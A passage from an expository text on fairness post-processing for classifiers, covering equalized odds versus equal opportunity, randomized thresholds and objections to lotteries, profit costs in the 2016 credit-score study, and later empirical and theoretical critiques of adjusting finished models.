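Group 1's polygon has its upper corner at (0.3, 0.7). The top edge of group 0's polygon runs from (0.2, 0.8) to (1, 1) and is at a height of 0.825 where FPR is 0.3, so group 1's corner lies below it. By symmetry the whole of group 1's polygon lies inside group 0's, and the shared region is simply group 1's polygon. Because half of the applicants are qualified, the fewest mistakes occur where TPR − FPR is largest. That is the corner (0.3, 0.7). Group 1 stays where it is and group 0 has to move there:

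0.8k + 0.2c = 0.7

0.2k + 0.8c = 0.3.

Adding the equations gives k + c = 1, and subtracting them gives 0.6(k − c) = 0.4, so k = 5/6 and c = 1/6. The employer could roll a die for each applicant in group 0 and reverse the model's decision if it lands on six. About 83 accepted applicants, 67 of them qualified, would then be refused, and about 83 refused applicants, 67 of them unqualified, would be accepted. This would lower accuracy from 80% to 70% in group 0 and from 75% to 70% overall.

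Equal opportunity requires only that the groups have the same TPR. The way to lower group 0's TPR to 0.7 that loses the least accuracy is to move along the polygon's edge from (0.2, 0.8) towards (0, 0), where FPR is always a quarter of TPR. The employer keeps 7/8 of its acceptances in group 0 and changes no refusals, so TPR is 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7 and FPR is 0.2 × 7/8 = 0.175. Accuracy in group 0 is then (0.7 + 0.825)/2 = 76.25%, and the average of the two groups is about 73.1%.

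| Rule | Group 0 (FPR, TPR) | Group 1 (FPR, TPR) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.7) | 75% |
| Equal opportunity | (0.175, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7) | 73.1% |
| Equalized odds | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7) | 70% |

A common TPR above 0.7 would not help, because the employer would have to accept people in group 1 whom the model rejects, and 70% of them are unqualified. Nobody in group 1 gains from either adjustment, which is the basis of a moral objection to equalizing error rates by making one group's predictions worse.

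The answer also depends on the loss. Suppose an unqualified recruit costs 2.5 times as much as a qualified one brings in. At (0.3, 0.7) the employer gains 350 and loses 150 × 2.5 = 375 in each group, so the best equalized odds rule it can derive from this model is to hire nobody. Under equal opportunity, it can still earn enough in group 0 (350 − 87.5 × 2.5 ≈ 131) to cover the loss of 25 in group 1. The rule with the least loss among those the criterion allows may still be one that nobody would want to use.

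### Adjusting a score

A score contains more information than a yes-or-no decision, so the decision maker has more ways to adjust it. A bank can set a separate threshold for each group, which lets it choose any point on that group's ROC curve. Sometimes this is enough for equalized odds. In the earlier case of 50 points added to every score in group 1, thresholds of 620 for group 0 and 670 for group 1 bring both groups to the same point. Hardt and colleagues describe such curves as matching. Curves that differ may still cross, and thresholds at the crossing also satisfy equalized odds, but the resulting predictor may perform poorly. With three or more groups, the curves are unlikely to all cross at the same point.

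In other cases the bank has to mix two thresholds within a group. Suppose it wants both groups at (0.2, 0.6), which lies on group 1's curve. In group 0, a threshold of 700 gives (0.05, 0.45) and a threshold of 600 gives (0.5, 0.9). If the bank uses 600 with probability 1/3 and 700 with probability 2/3, the rates in group 0 are

FPR = 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.2

TPR = 2/3 × 0.45 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.6.

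An applicant in group 0 with a score above 700 always gets the loan, one with a score below 600 never does, and one in between has a one-in-three chance.

Mixing two thresholds reaches a point on the straight line between their points on the curve. These lines fill the curve's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the curve, so two thresholds are enough to reach any point in it. For a given FPR, a group can have any TPR from the diagonal up to the top of its hull. Equalized odds requires the groups to share both rates, so the highest TPR it allows at each FPR is the pointwise minimum of the groups' curves, once any dents have been filled in. If the bank can accept at most 75% of repayers in group 0 at an FPR of 20%, but only 60% in group 1, it can accept at most 60% in both at that FPR. When the curves cross, one group sets the limit at low false positive rates and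 the other at high ones.

Hardt and colleagues find the best point on this minimum curve by ternary search, which compares the loss at two points, discards the part of the curve beyond the worse one, and repeats. Their printed objective omits Pr(Y = 0) and Pr(Y = 1), so it gives the wrong point unless the two outcomes are equally common or the costs already include these weights. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) includes both probabilities. An ROC curve estimated from a finite data set consists of straight segments, so its hull is a polygon and a linear program can also find the best point.

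Equal opportunity usually requires no randomization. If a group's ROC curve is continuous, lowering the threshold moves its TPR through every value from 0 to 1, so the bank can choose a threshold for each group that gives exactly the TPR it wants. It then only has to find the best common TPR. When many people share a score, the curve is not continuous, because TPR jumps as the threshold passes that score. A yes-or-no model is the extreme case, which is why the employer needed a lottery to keep 7/8 of its acceptances.

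Continuity guarantees that suitable thresholds exist. For them to be the best choice, the ROC curves must also be concave, though Hardt and colleagues do not state this condition. Where a curve is not concave, choosing randomly between two thresholds gives a lower FPR for the same TPR. A score that ranks people correctly by their chance of repaying has a concave curve.

Shared scores can also make randomization necessary under other criteria. In *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) construct a population with two equally large groups. Everyone in the first group looks alike, and 75% of them have Y = 1. Half of the second group has a 50% chance of Y = 1, and the other half has no chance. Without randomization, demographic parity allows only accepting everyone or accepting no one, and each rule is wrong half the time. Accepting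 a random half of the first group and everyone with a 50% chance in the second is wrong only 37.5% of the time.

### Why the rule needs only the best score

A derived predictor uses only an applicant's score and group. Hardt and colleagues prove that a rule using the applicant's whole file cannot do better if the score is Bayes optimal, meaning that R* = E[Y ∣ X, A] is the true probability of repayment given all the features and the group.

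Any rule f(X, A) that satisfies equalized odds can be replaced by an equally good one that uses only the score R*, the group A and chance. For an applicant from group a with R* = r, the bank draws a random file X′ from the people in group a who also have R* = r, and gives the applicant the decision f(X′, a). This new rule is a derived predictor because it uses only r, a and chance. It accepts the same share of people at each score in each group as the old rule did. Since R* already captures everything the features reveal about repayment, neither the real file nor the substitute gives any further information about Y. The joint distribution of decision, outcome and group is therefore the same under both rules, and so are the expected loss and the error rates.

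The argument works for any criterion that depends only on that joint distribution, including equal opportunity and demographic parity. It also shows that randomness can enter when two applicants have the same R*, because the original rule may have used their files to distinguish between them, whereas the derived rule does so at random.

No bank has the Bayes optimal score, so Hardt and colleagues also ask how much an imperfect score R̂ costs. They measure its distance from R* by

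d_K(R̂, R*) = max over a, y and t of | Pr(R̂ > t ∣ A = a, Y = y) − Pr(R* > t ∣ A = a, Y = y) |.

This "conditional Kolmogorov distance" is the largest difference between the two scores' true or false positive rates, in any group and at any threshold. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the best equalized odds predictor derived from R̂ has an expected loss of at most

(loss of the best possible equalized odds predictor) + 2√2 × d_K(R̂, R*).

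The same bound holds for equal opportunity. If the rates never differ by more than 2 percentage points, the adjusted R̂ has an error rate at most 5.7 points above that of the best fair rule. To prove this, Hardt and colleagues apply the optimal rule's thresholds to R̂. Each group's rates are then close to the optimal point, though they may differ between groups, and there is always a nearby point that both groups can reach. The constant in the bound is larger than necessary, because this shared point differs from the optimal one by at most d_K in either rate. The extra loss is therefore at most d_K, or 2 points in this example.

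The bound compares one fair rule with another, and both may be inaccurate and much worse than the unadjusted model, as Hardt and colleagues point out. d_K also takes the maximum over all groups, so a score that is excellent for the majority and poor for a small minority has a large d_K and therefore a weak guarantee. The bank cannot calculate d_K, because nobody knows R*. Other researchers have constructed cases in which adjusting a score that is not Bayes optimal gives poor results.

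The guarantee also does not extend to a model that outputs only yes or no. Tang and Zhang (2022) show in *Attainability and Optimality* that adjusting such a model amounts to training a fair one under extra restrictions, so the adjusted model can never be better than a fair model trained directly and is sometimes worse. Hardt and colleagues advise decision makers to invest in better features and more data first, and to use post-processing only when that is no longer an option.

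### The objection to lotteries

Satisfying equalized odds exactly usually requires randomized decisions. Tang and Zhang prove that a deterministic rule can do so only if the features are distributed across groups in just the right way, whereas a randomized rule that is better than guessing exists under mild assumptions. No such rule exists if the model is no better than chance for one group, because that group's polygon then shrinks to the diagonal. Many people would object to a bank using chance to decide who gets a mortgage.

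Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed version of this objection in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*. They applied the two-threshold method to the American credit data used in the 2016 paper. White applicants with rescaled scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. This violates the principle of Dwork and colleagues that similar people should have similar chances.

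Small and colleagues also object that no score gave a Black applicant the 50% chance of acceptance that some white applicants had, or a white applicant the 97.2% chance that some Black applicants had. They propose a criterion called equalized individual odds, which requires that any probability of acceptance available at some score in one group also be available at some score in every other group.

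*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) includes the objection that the people whose decisions are randomized are not necessarily those whose outcomes are hardest to predict. In the hiring example, randomization can deny the best applicant in group 0 a job as easily as a borderline one. This is a good reason to adjust a score where there is one, since the two-threshold rule does not randomize decisions for people with the highest or lowest scores. Agarwal and Deshpande also note that the same person may get different decisions on different occasions. An applicant with a one-in-three chance who can apply to the bank three times has a 70% chance of being accepted at least once, so the bank's error rates will no longer be the ones it calculated.

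To make the lottery less arbitrary, Small and colleagues replace the flat chance between the two thresholds with one that rises smoothly with the score. In the simplest version, the chance between 600 and 700 changes from a flat 1/3 to one that climbs from 0 at 600 to 1/3 at about 667, and then more steeply to 1 at 700. The average over the range is still 1/3. Because people are not spread evenly over the scores, the bank has to refit the thresholds to restore equalized odds. After this change, the white applicant with 49.5 was between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25, depending on the curve.

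Small and colleagues report that accuracy hardly changed. For white applicants, it was 82.42% with the flat lottery and 82.44% with the straight-line version. Little change was possible because a group's accuracy depends only on its base rate, TPR and FPR, so any two lotteries that give a group the same TPR and FPR are equally accurate. The bank can therefore choose the lottery on other grounds. Hardt and colleagues chose to randomize as few people as possible. A smooth curve may put more people into the lottery, and Small and colleagues leave the search for curves that minimize this number to future work.

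Smoothing solves only part of the problem. In the straight-line version, one point of score can still change a Black applicant's chance of a loan by up to 22 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a white applicant. Hispanic applicants, whose scores were the least predictive at the chosen point, have no lottery. They get a loan only if they score 30 or more, so one point can change their chance from 0 to 1. The solution also fails equalized individual odds across the four groups, because Hispanic applicants' only chances are 0 and 1, while other groups have every chance in between.

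Fixing each person's random number in advance would prevent them from getting a new one by applying again. A hash function can do this by turning a person's data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. The bank accepts the person if the number falls below a cut-off set by their chance of acceptance. Ordinary hashing would give nearly identical applicants unrelated numbers, so *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) combines two hash functions. One usually puts similar people in the same bucket, and the other gives each bucket its number. Similar people then tend to get the same decision, though it still depends on an arbitrary number.

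Some writers defend lotteries as fair in themselves. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that people with a claim to a scarce good deserve a chance of getting it, even if they do not receive it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have acted on similar ideas by choosing at random among proposals above a quality threshold.

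These precedents give limited support to the lotteries that equalized odds requires. Broome's argument concerns people with claims to something scarce, but a bank can often lend to everyone it expects to repay. A funder's lottery also gives every proposal in the pool the same chance, whereas the chances under equalized odds differ by group. The bank sets them to reproduce the error rates of the group its score predicts worst, not to reflect the strength of anyone's claim.

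Funders have faced the same difficulties. A lottery above a threshold can reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds, and *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) discusses evidence that a tiny change to a single review can replace guaranteed selection with a lottery among all applicants. Its remedy is also a smoother lottery, but this may not persuade the public. In a survey about how to choose between conflicting models, *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) found that participants strongly disliked randomization. One suggested explanation is that people expect machine learning to find the best allocation, so a lottery seems crude.

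A bank that wants to avoid randomizing its decisions can adopt equal opportunity, which needs only one threshold per group, or accept approximate equality.

### Allowing small differences

Rates that are equal in past data will differ somewhat among new applicants, because they are only estimates. With 500 qualified people in a group, a measured TPR of 70% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The 2016 method and *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019), which builds on it, both treat the estimated rates as exact.

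Cruz and Hardt allow the groups' true positive rates to differ by up to r, and their false positive rates by up to r. Each group now has its own point inside its own hull, within r of the other groups' points in each coordinate. The loss is still linear in the points' coordinates, so a linear program finds the best solution. Cruz and Hardt have released software for this, called error-parity.

In the hiring example, a tolerance of 5 points lets group 0 stay at (0.25, 0.75) while group 1 remains at (0.3, 0.7). The employer reverses one decision in twelve instead of one in six, and overall accuracy is 72.5%, a loss half as large as under exact equality. With a tolerance of 10 points, the employer could keep the original decisions.

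When the predictor outputs a score, tolerating small differences in error rates between groups can remove the need to randomize. Exact equality requires every group except the weakest to operate below its own ROC curve, which is possible only by randomly mixing thresholds. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, a tolerance of 0.05 lets every group return to the edge of the convex hull of its ROC curve, and the best rule no longer randomizes. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) presents a method with the same trade-off. The method adds random noise to the model's estimates to achieve exact fairness, but a user who objects to different decisions for identical people can turn off the noise and accept approximate fairness.

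Relaxing the criterion does not make the theory much harder. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives the most accurate rules that satisfy equalized odds within a given tolerance. It shows that these rules all belong to a family with two adjustable numbers, so one can be found by searching over those two numbers.

### More than two outcomes

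Many predictions have more than two possible answers, such as whether a borrower will pay on time, pay late or default. The general definition of equalized odds covers these cases. With three outcomes, each group has nine rates to equalize, one for each pair of true and predicted outcomes, and six of them can vary independently.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual multi-class definition of equal opportunity, which treats no outcome as the advantaged one and requires the share of correct predictions for each true outcome to be the same in every group. With only two outcomes, this means equal rates of correct acceptance and equal rates of correct refusal across groups, which is equalized odds. A developer who runs a multi-class "equal opportunity" method on a yes-or-no problem therefore enforces equalized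 odds, which is stricter than the two-outcome version of equal opportunity.

The mixing probabilities generalise in the same way. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) arranges them in a matrix P for each group, where each entry is the chance of changing the model's prediction k into the final prediction i. If the matrix Z holds the model's original rates for the group, the adjusted rates are

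W = P × Z.

For two outcomes, this is the pair of equations for k and c in the hiring example. With three outcomes, each group has six free probabilities instead of two, but the adjusted rates are still linear in the mixing probabilities, so the problem is a linear program.

Like the original method for yes-or-no decisions, this one discards how confident the model was. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, use the model's estimated probabilities instead. Their rule gives each person a probability of receiving each prediction, and they express each fairness condition as a quantity whose average must not exceed zero. Approximate equalized odds with four groups and three outcomes produces 72 such conditions. The ideal rule assigns a weight to each condition and chooses the prediction with the lowest sum of expected error and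 weighted quantities, randomizing only between predictions that tie.

Chzhen and colleagues prove guarantees for finite samples, covering the loss and the size of any violation, which Hardt and colleagues did not do in 2016. The guarantees weaken if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The same method can also be used to let a model abstain from some predictions, or to limit how many decisions change when a new model replaces an old one.

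The 2016 method needs to know each applicant's group, a requirement that Zhang and colleagues remove. Their rule uses a person's features to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each group, then uses these estimates to adjust the value of each prediction. They give one version for use during training and another for use afterwards, and prove that both approach the best possible combination of accuracy and fairness as the amount of data grows.

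To make the calculation manageable, they also smooth the rule. If β_i is the adjusted value of prediction i for a given person, the rule chooses it with probability

exp(β_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(β_j/τ),

where τ controls the amount of smoothing. Everyone then faces a lottery, including a borrower whom the model considers almost certain to pay on time. A small τ concentrates the randomness on people for whom two predictions have nearly the same value.

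## What do the criteria cost in accuracy and profit?

A lender that adjusts its decisions to meet a fairness criterion will usually lose some expected profit. It cannot gain any, because it was already free to make the same decisions. Hardt and colleagues estimated the loss using American credit data from 2003.

### The credit-score study

The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which combined a national sample of credit records with Social Security data on race. Hardt and colleagues used its TransRisk scores, a type of credit score from the reporting agency TransUnion, for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. They report a sample of 301,536 scores. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months.

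Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a loan at the best rates, and 18% of people with that score default on some account. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. Lending to a defaulter costs this lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing a non-defaulter. They then calculated the most profitable thresholds under five rules.

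| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its own most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | The same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Loans for the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same, and also loans for the same share of defaulters in each group | 80.2% |
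| Demographic parity | Loans for the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of the 30.2% that demographic parity costs.

The race-blind rule sacrifices little profit because a given score corresponds to nearly the same default risk in every group. But the Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than other borrowers with similar scores, and Asian borrowers less often than their scores predicted. A lender free to use race would therefore tend to set a higher threshold for Black applicants, leaving them even worse off than under the race-blind rule.

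Under both of these rules, Black people who would not default find it much harder to get a loan than non-defaulters in other groups. The textbook chapter *Classification* repeats the analysis for a lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. When that lender maximizes profit, Asian non-defaulters get loans at twice the rate of Black non-defaulters. Under demographic parity, Black non-defaulters qualify more easily than other non-defaulters, but Black defaulters also get loans at more than three times the rate of Asian defaulters.

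Equal opportunity sets thresholds between these extremes, and minority defaulters are more likely to get a loan than other defaulters. Equalized odds removes that difference but makes the lender more cautious, so non-defaulters in all four groups find it slightly harder to get a loan.

### Why equalized odds costs more than equal opportunity

The score predicts default most accurately for white people, who make up most of the sample. The lender can still use that accuracy under equal opportunity, but equalized odds requires it to classify white applicants as poorly as the group for which the score is least accurate.

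For example, suppose a lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default. It has 900 applicants from a majority and 100 from a minority, and 80% of each group would repay. In the majority, the most profitable threshold accepts 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. The lender's score predicts repayment less accurately for the minority, so its options there are to accept 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, or 80% of repayers and 50% of defaulters.

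| Rule | Majority (FPR, TPR) | Minority (FPR, TPR) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | (20%, 80%) | (20%, 60%) | 464 |
| Equal opportunity | (20%, 80%) | (50%, 80%) | 456 |
| Equalized odds | (20%, 60%) | (20%, 60%) | 320 |

Equal opportunity costs the lender 8 units of profit. The lender makes loans to 16 more repayers in the minority and to 6 more defaulters, so it gains 16 units and loses 24. Equalized odds costs 144 units, because 144 repayers in the majority lose their loans. The lender treats the minority as it did before, so nobody in that group gains.

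A smaller minority lowers the cost of equal opportunity but raises the cost of equalized odds. If only 10 of the 1,000 applicants belonged to the minority, equal opportunity would cost less than 1 unit and equalized odds about 158.

### Limits of the credit data

The Federal Reserve obtained the credit records of 301,536 people, about a fifth of whom had no score. According to *Classification*, 174,047 people in the four groups had both a score and a recorded outcome, and 133,165 of them were white. Black people were less likely than others to have a score. Lenders that require a score may turn away people without one, and no choice of threshold would help those people.

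Some of the group labels are also estimates. Until 1981, people applying for a Social Security card could describe themselves only as white, black or other. The Federal Reserve used a statistical model to predict which of them would have chosen Hispanic or Asian if given the option.

The choice of target matters more. TransUnion designed this score to predict trouble on existing accounts, and the study's outcome is default on any account. Hardt and colleagues note that at a score of 620, a new loan has only about a 2% chance of default. A lender that broke even at that score would lose 49 times as much on a default as it earned on a good loan, so a ratio of 4.6 does not apply to new loans. They chose default on any account because a higher default rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see.

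The lender is also highly simplified. It makes the same profit on every good loan, and cannot charge riskier borrowers more or lend them less. The published data are aggregates, so nobody can use them to retrain the score with a fairness criterion in mind. *Classification* warns that changing only the thresholds may give an "overly pessimistic" picture of profit, and reports no profit figures, partly because its cost ratio is arbitrary. The percentages in the 2016 study are therefore a poor guide to what a bank would lose today, and are more useful for showing why the rules differ in cost.

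### Does the cost encourage better prediction?

Hardt and colleagues think it is good that the decision maker bears a cost. A lender that only maximizes profit may not bother to predict well for a small group. It refuses many good borrowers in that group, who can do nothing about the quality of its score. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to accept good borrowers at the same rate in every group, and its poor predictions lead to extra defaults, which cost it money. It can reduce this cost by collecting better data. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive web page that accompanies the 2016 paper, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" onto the creators of the score.

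If the lender in the example above could make its score as accurate for the minority as for the majority, its profit would be 480 under all three rules. The improvement would be worth 16 units to a lender with no constraint, 24 under equal opportunity and 160 under equalized odds. The incentive is so large under equalized odds because better predictions for 100 people would let the lender use the accuracy it already has for the other 900.

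Fu, Aseri and colleagues, in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, reach the opposite conclusion. They compare equal opportunity with a rule that sets the same cut-off for everyone, in a model where the firm chooses how much effort, s, to put into accuracy. Each group has a number γ for how quickly effort separates good applicants from bad ones. Good applicants' scores are spread evenly between γs and 1, and bad applicants' scores between 0 and 1 − γs, so the two distributions are identical when the firm makes no effort. The protected group has the lower γ, so the firm always predicts less accurately for it.

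Suppose γ is 1 for the regular group and 0.5 for the protected group.

| Rule | Effort | Cut-off, regular / protected | Good applicants accepted, regular / protected | Bad applicants accepted, regular / protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off | 0.4 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 67% / 50% | 0% / 25% |
| Equal opportunity, same effort | 0.4 | 0.60 / 0.47 | 67% / 67% | 0% / 42% |
| Equal opportunity, less effort | 0.3 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 43% / 43% | 0% / 25% |

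Equal opportunity would help good applicants in the protected group, as its supporters expect, if the firm kept its effort at 0.4. But the rule gives the firm a reason to reduce its effort. Each improvement in accuracy is worth less to the firm, because accepting more good applicants from the regular group obliges it to accept more bad ones from the protected group. Fu and colleagues compare this to a tax on learning. In the last row, the firm has cut its effort to 0.3 and raised both cut-offs. Good applicants in the protected group now have a 43% chance of acceptance, down from 50% when everyone faced the same cut-off. These effort levels maximize profit in the model for one set of costs, under which the firm's losses would exceed its earnings by about 15% if it accepted everyone in the protected group.

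Fu and colleagues prove that the firm's effort and profit are never higher under equal opportunity than under a single cut-off, and that good applicants in the regular group never do better. When bad applicants are common or expensive enough, the firm accepts fewer good applicants from the protected group. Otherwise it accepts more of them, but a smaller share of everyone it accepts from that group is good. The firm also invests less under equal opportunity when the model includes competing firms, or a second period in which past acceptances improve later predictions.

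The two arguments differ mainly in what the firm can buy. In the model of Fu and colleagues, the only kind of effort always improves predictions more for the regular group. Spending more therefore widens the gap in accuracy that makes equal opportunity expensive. Hardt and colleagues hope the firm will spend money on the protected group alone, but in this model it cannot. A bank that buys a more powerful model for all its applicants may resemble the firm that Fu and colleagues describe. A bank that starts collecting records of rent payments, which the Federal Reserve suggested would give a broader picture of recent immigrants and others, is closer to the firm that Hardt and colleagues have in mind.

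There is little evidence about which kind of investment is more common. Neither Hardt and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues observed how a real firm changed its spending under such a rule. Fu and colleagues did check their assumption that predictions are worse for protected groups. On 3,776 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, their best prediction model was 73% accurate for men and 65% for women. They say they are not defending the single cut-off. Their model of firms leaves out prejudiced ones, which they consider the main reason for anti-discrimination law. They conclude that the better remedy is to reduce the gap in accuracy itself, a goal Hardt and colleagues share.

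### How large the cost is elsewhere

The profit ranking of the rules in the credit study doesn't hold everywhere. Wattenberg and colleagues simulate a bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. Its two groups of customers are equally likely to repay, but their scores are distributed differently. For this bank, equal opportunity is slightly less profitable than demographic parity. When groups have the same repayment rate, a bank can select equal shares of each without departing from the actual outcomes.

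In field research reported in 2021, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani found that applying a criterion close to equal opportunity caused a negligible loss of accuracy in public programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. Each programme used a model to choose the limited number of people it could help. The researchers adjusted the selection so that the programmes reached people in need at similar rates in each group.

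To even out the groups, programmes of this kind replace some people just above the cut-off with people just below it, who are almost as likely to need help. The first replacements barely reduce accuracy, but the loss grows as the programme moves further from the cut-off. When the gap between groups is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the loss from closing it. The same reasoning applies to the profit of a lender that moves its thresholds slightly to meet equal opportunity. Equalized odds is different because the lender has to make worse decisions about the groups it predicts well, and even a small step in that direction reduces profit.

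More recent work is less reassuring. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, write that existing methods for adjusting a finished model often make it much less accurate, though their study covers only demographic parity. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, ran eight evaluations of ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the free software package Fairlearn that sets different thresholds for different groups. Each evaluation used the tool to impose demographic parity and equalized odds separately on two or three types of model. The table gives the largest difference in error rates between groups for one type, gradient boosting, before and after the tool imposed equalized odds. The accuracy figures cover all the types that Narla measured and come from the runs that imposed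 demographic parity.

| Evaluation | Groups compared by | Error-rate gap before → after equalized odds | Accuracy lost under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 100 → 66 points | 3.5 points or less |
| Income (US census data) | Race | 77 → 42 | 3.5 points or less |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 53 → 1 | Not measured |
| Consumer loans (Lending Club) | Income | 5 → 5 | Not measured |
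| Agricultural loans | Type of business | 7 → 18 | Not measured |
| Benchmark collection (FairGround) | Race | 52 → 2 | 1.0 to 15.9 points |
| Use of health care | Race | 6 → 4 | 7.1 to 13.3 points |
| School mathematics | Sex | 31 → 11 | 7.6 points for two models |

The bar exam and FairGround evaluations use the same data on law students, so there are only seven independent sources. Imposing equalized odds narrowed the error-rate gap in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and evaluation and widened it in the other 6.

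Narla's main finding is that the tool helps most where the original gap is large. When selection rates differed by more than 20 points, imposing demographic parity narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. When they differed by less than 5 points, it widened the gap in 3 of 4. For instance, one agricultural lending model's gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A lender that applies the tool to every model without first checking the size of the gap may create a disparity where there was almost none.

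Most of the failures with large gaps were measurement problems. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a few people could produce a gap of 100 points. Without these two groups, the gap was 30 points. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, the tool narrowed the gap in selection rates in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure involved a random forest, a type of model that can almost memorise its training data. Thresholds chosen on that data worked badly for new people, and choosing them on separate data solved the problem.

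The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the tool changed the goal as well as imposing fairness. The original models used a standard threshold, which suits overall accuracy. The tool maximized balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of people with Y = 0 who are refused). Suppose 90% of students pass an exam. Predicting that everyone will pass is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. A model that correctly identifies 75% of those who pass and 75% of those who fail scores 75% on both measures. Switching from the first model to the second lowers accuracy by 15 points, even without a fairness rule. A change like this might explain much of the loss on the law school data, where the original models were about 91% accurate. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

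In the Lending Club results, one model at first predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the adjustment for the new goal, the ratio was close to 1, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in all four groups. Before the adjustment it had predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers, and the true default rate was 20%. A bank that followed the adjusted predictions would refuse similar shares of rich and poor borrowers, including many who would repay.

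### Costs on paper and costs in the world

All these estimates compare decisions with recorded outcomes. When the records are biased, a model can match them less often and still predict people's true outcomes more accurately. Even when the records are accurate, a lender's profit doesn't show the full effect of a criterion, because it leaves out what borrowers gain and lose.

In the example with 900 majority and 100 minority applicants, equal opportunity cost the lender 8 units and gave loans to 16 more repayers and 6 more defaulters. Let b be the average benefit of a loan to someone who repays it, and h the average harm to someone who defaults. The harm can be considerable, since a default lowers a person's credit score and makes it harder to borrow again, as Fu and colleagues point out. The lender and its applicants together are better off if

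16b − 6h > 8.

If a default does as much harm to a borrower as a repaid loan earns for the lender (h = 1), the change is worthwhile when b is above 0.875. A loan that lets someone keep a job or start a business could easily be worth that much, but one that replaces a slightly more expensive loan probably isn't.

The same calculation makes equalized odds look worse than the profit figures alone do. The lender loses 144 units, 144 people who would have repaid their loans each lose b, and nobody else gets a loan in their place. These losses last until the lender improves its score for the minority.

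## Is it better to adjust a finished model or to constrain its training?

Theory partly supports the view that constraining training works better than adjusting a finished model, but the largest experiment on the question contradicts it. Adjustment can only rearrange the output of a model trained with no fairness condition, so a lender's losses might come from the method rather than the criterion. A model trained to satisfy equalized odds from the start might do better, and many researchers assume that it would. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, states that in-training methods typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

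### A case where adjustment fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the main theoretical argument against adjustment. Srebro co-wrote both this paper and the 2016 one. In the 2017 paper's example, group membership A matches the outcome Y with probability 1 − ε, and a single feature X matches Y with probability 1 − 2ε, where ε is less than 1/4.

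Take ε = 0.05 and let X be an applicant's payment record, good or bad. Half of all applicants would repay, including 95% of group 1 and 5% of group 0. In both groups, 90% of repayers have a good record and 90% of defaulters have a bad one. The chance that an applicant would repay is then:

| | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 32.1% | 0.6% |

A classifier trained only to avoid mistakes accepts anyone with a chance of repaying above 50%, which means everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0. It ignores the payment record and is wrong 5% of the time. Because it treats all members of a group alike, the only way to adjust its decisions to satisfy equalized odds is to give everyone the same chance of a loan, which is wrong half the time. A lender that used the payment record alone would also satisfy equalized odds, and would be wrong only 10% of the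 time.

Adjustment fails here because the classifier discarded the probabilities. A lender that still had the table could accept people in group 1 with a chance above 90% and people in group 0 with a chance above 10%, who are exactly the people with good records. Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge that adjustment works well on a nearly optimal score trained with squared loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. Training with the hinge loss, a common substitute for counting mistakes, leads to the same failure.

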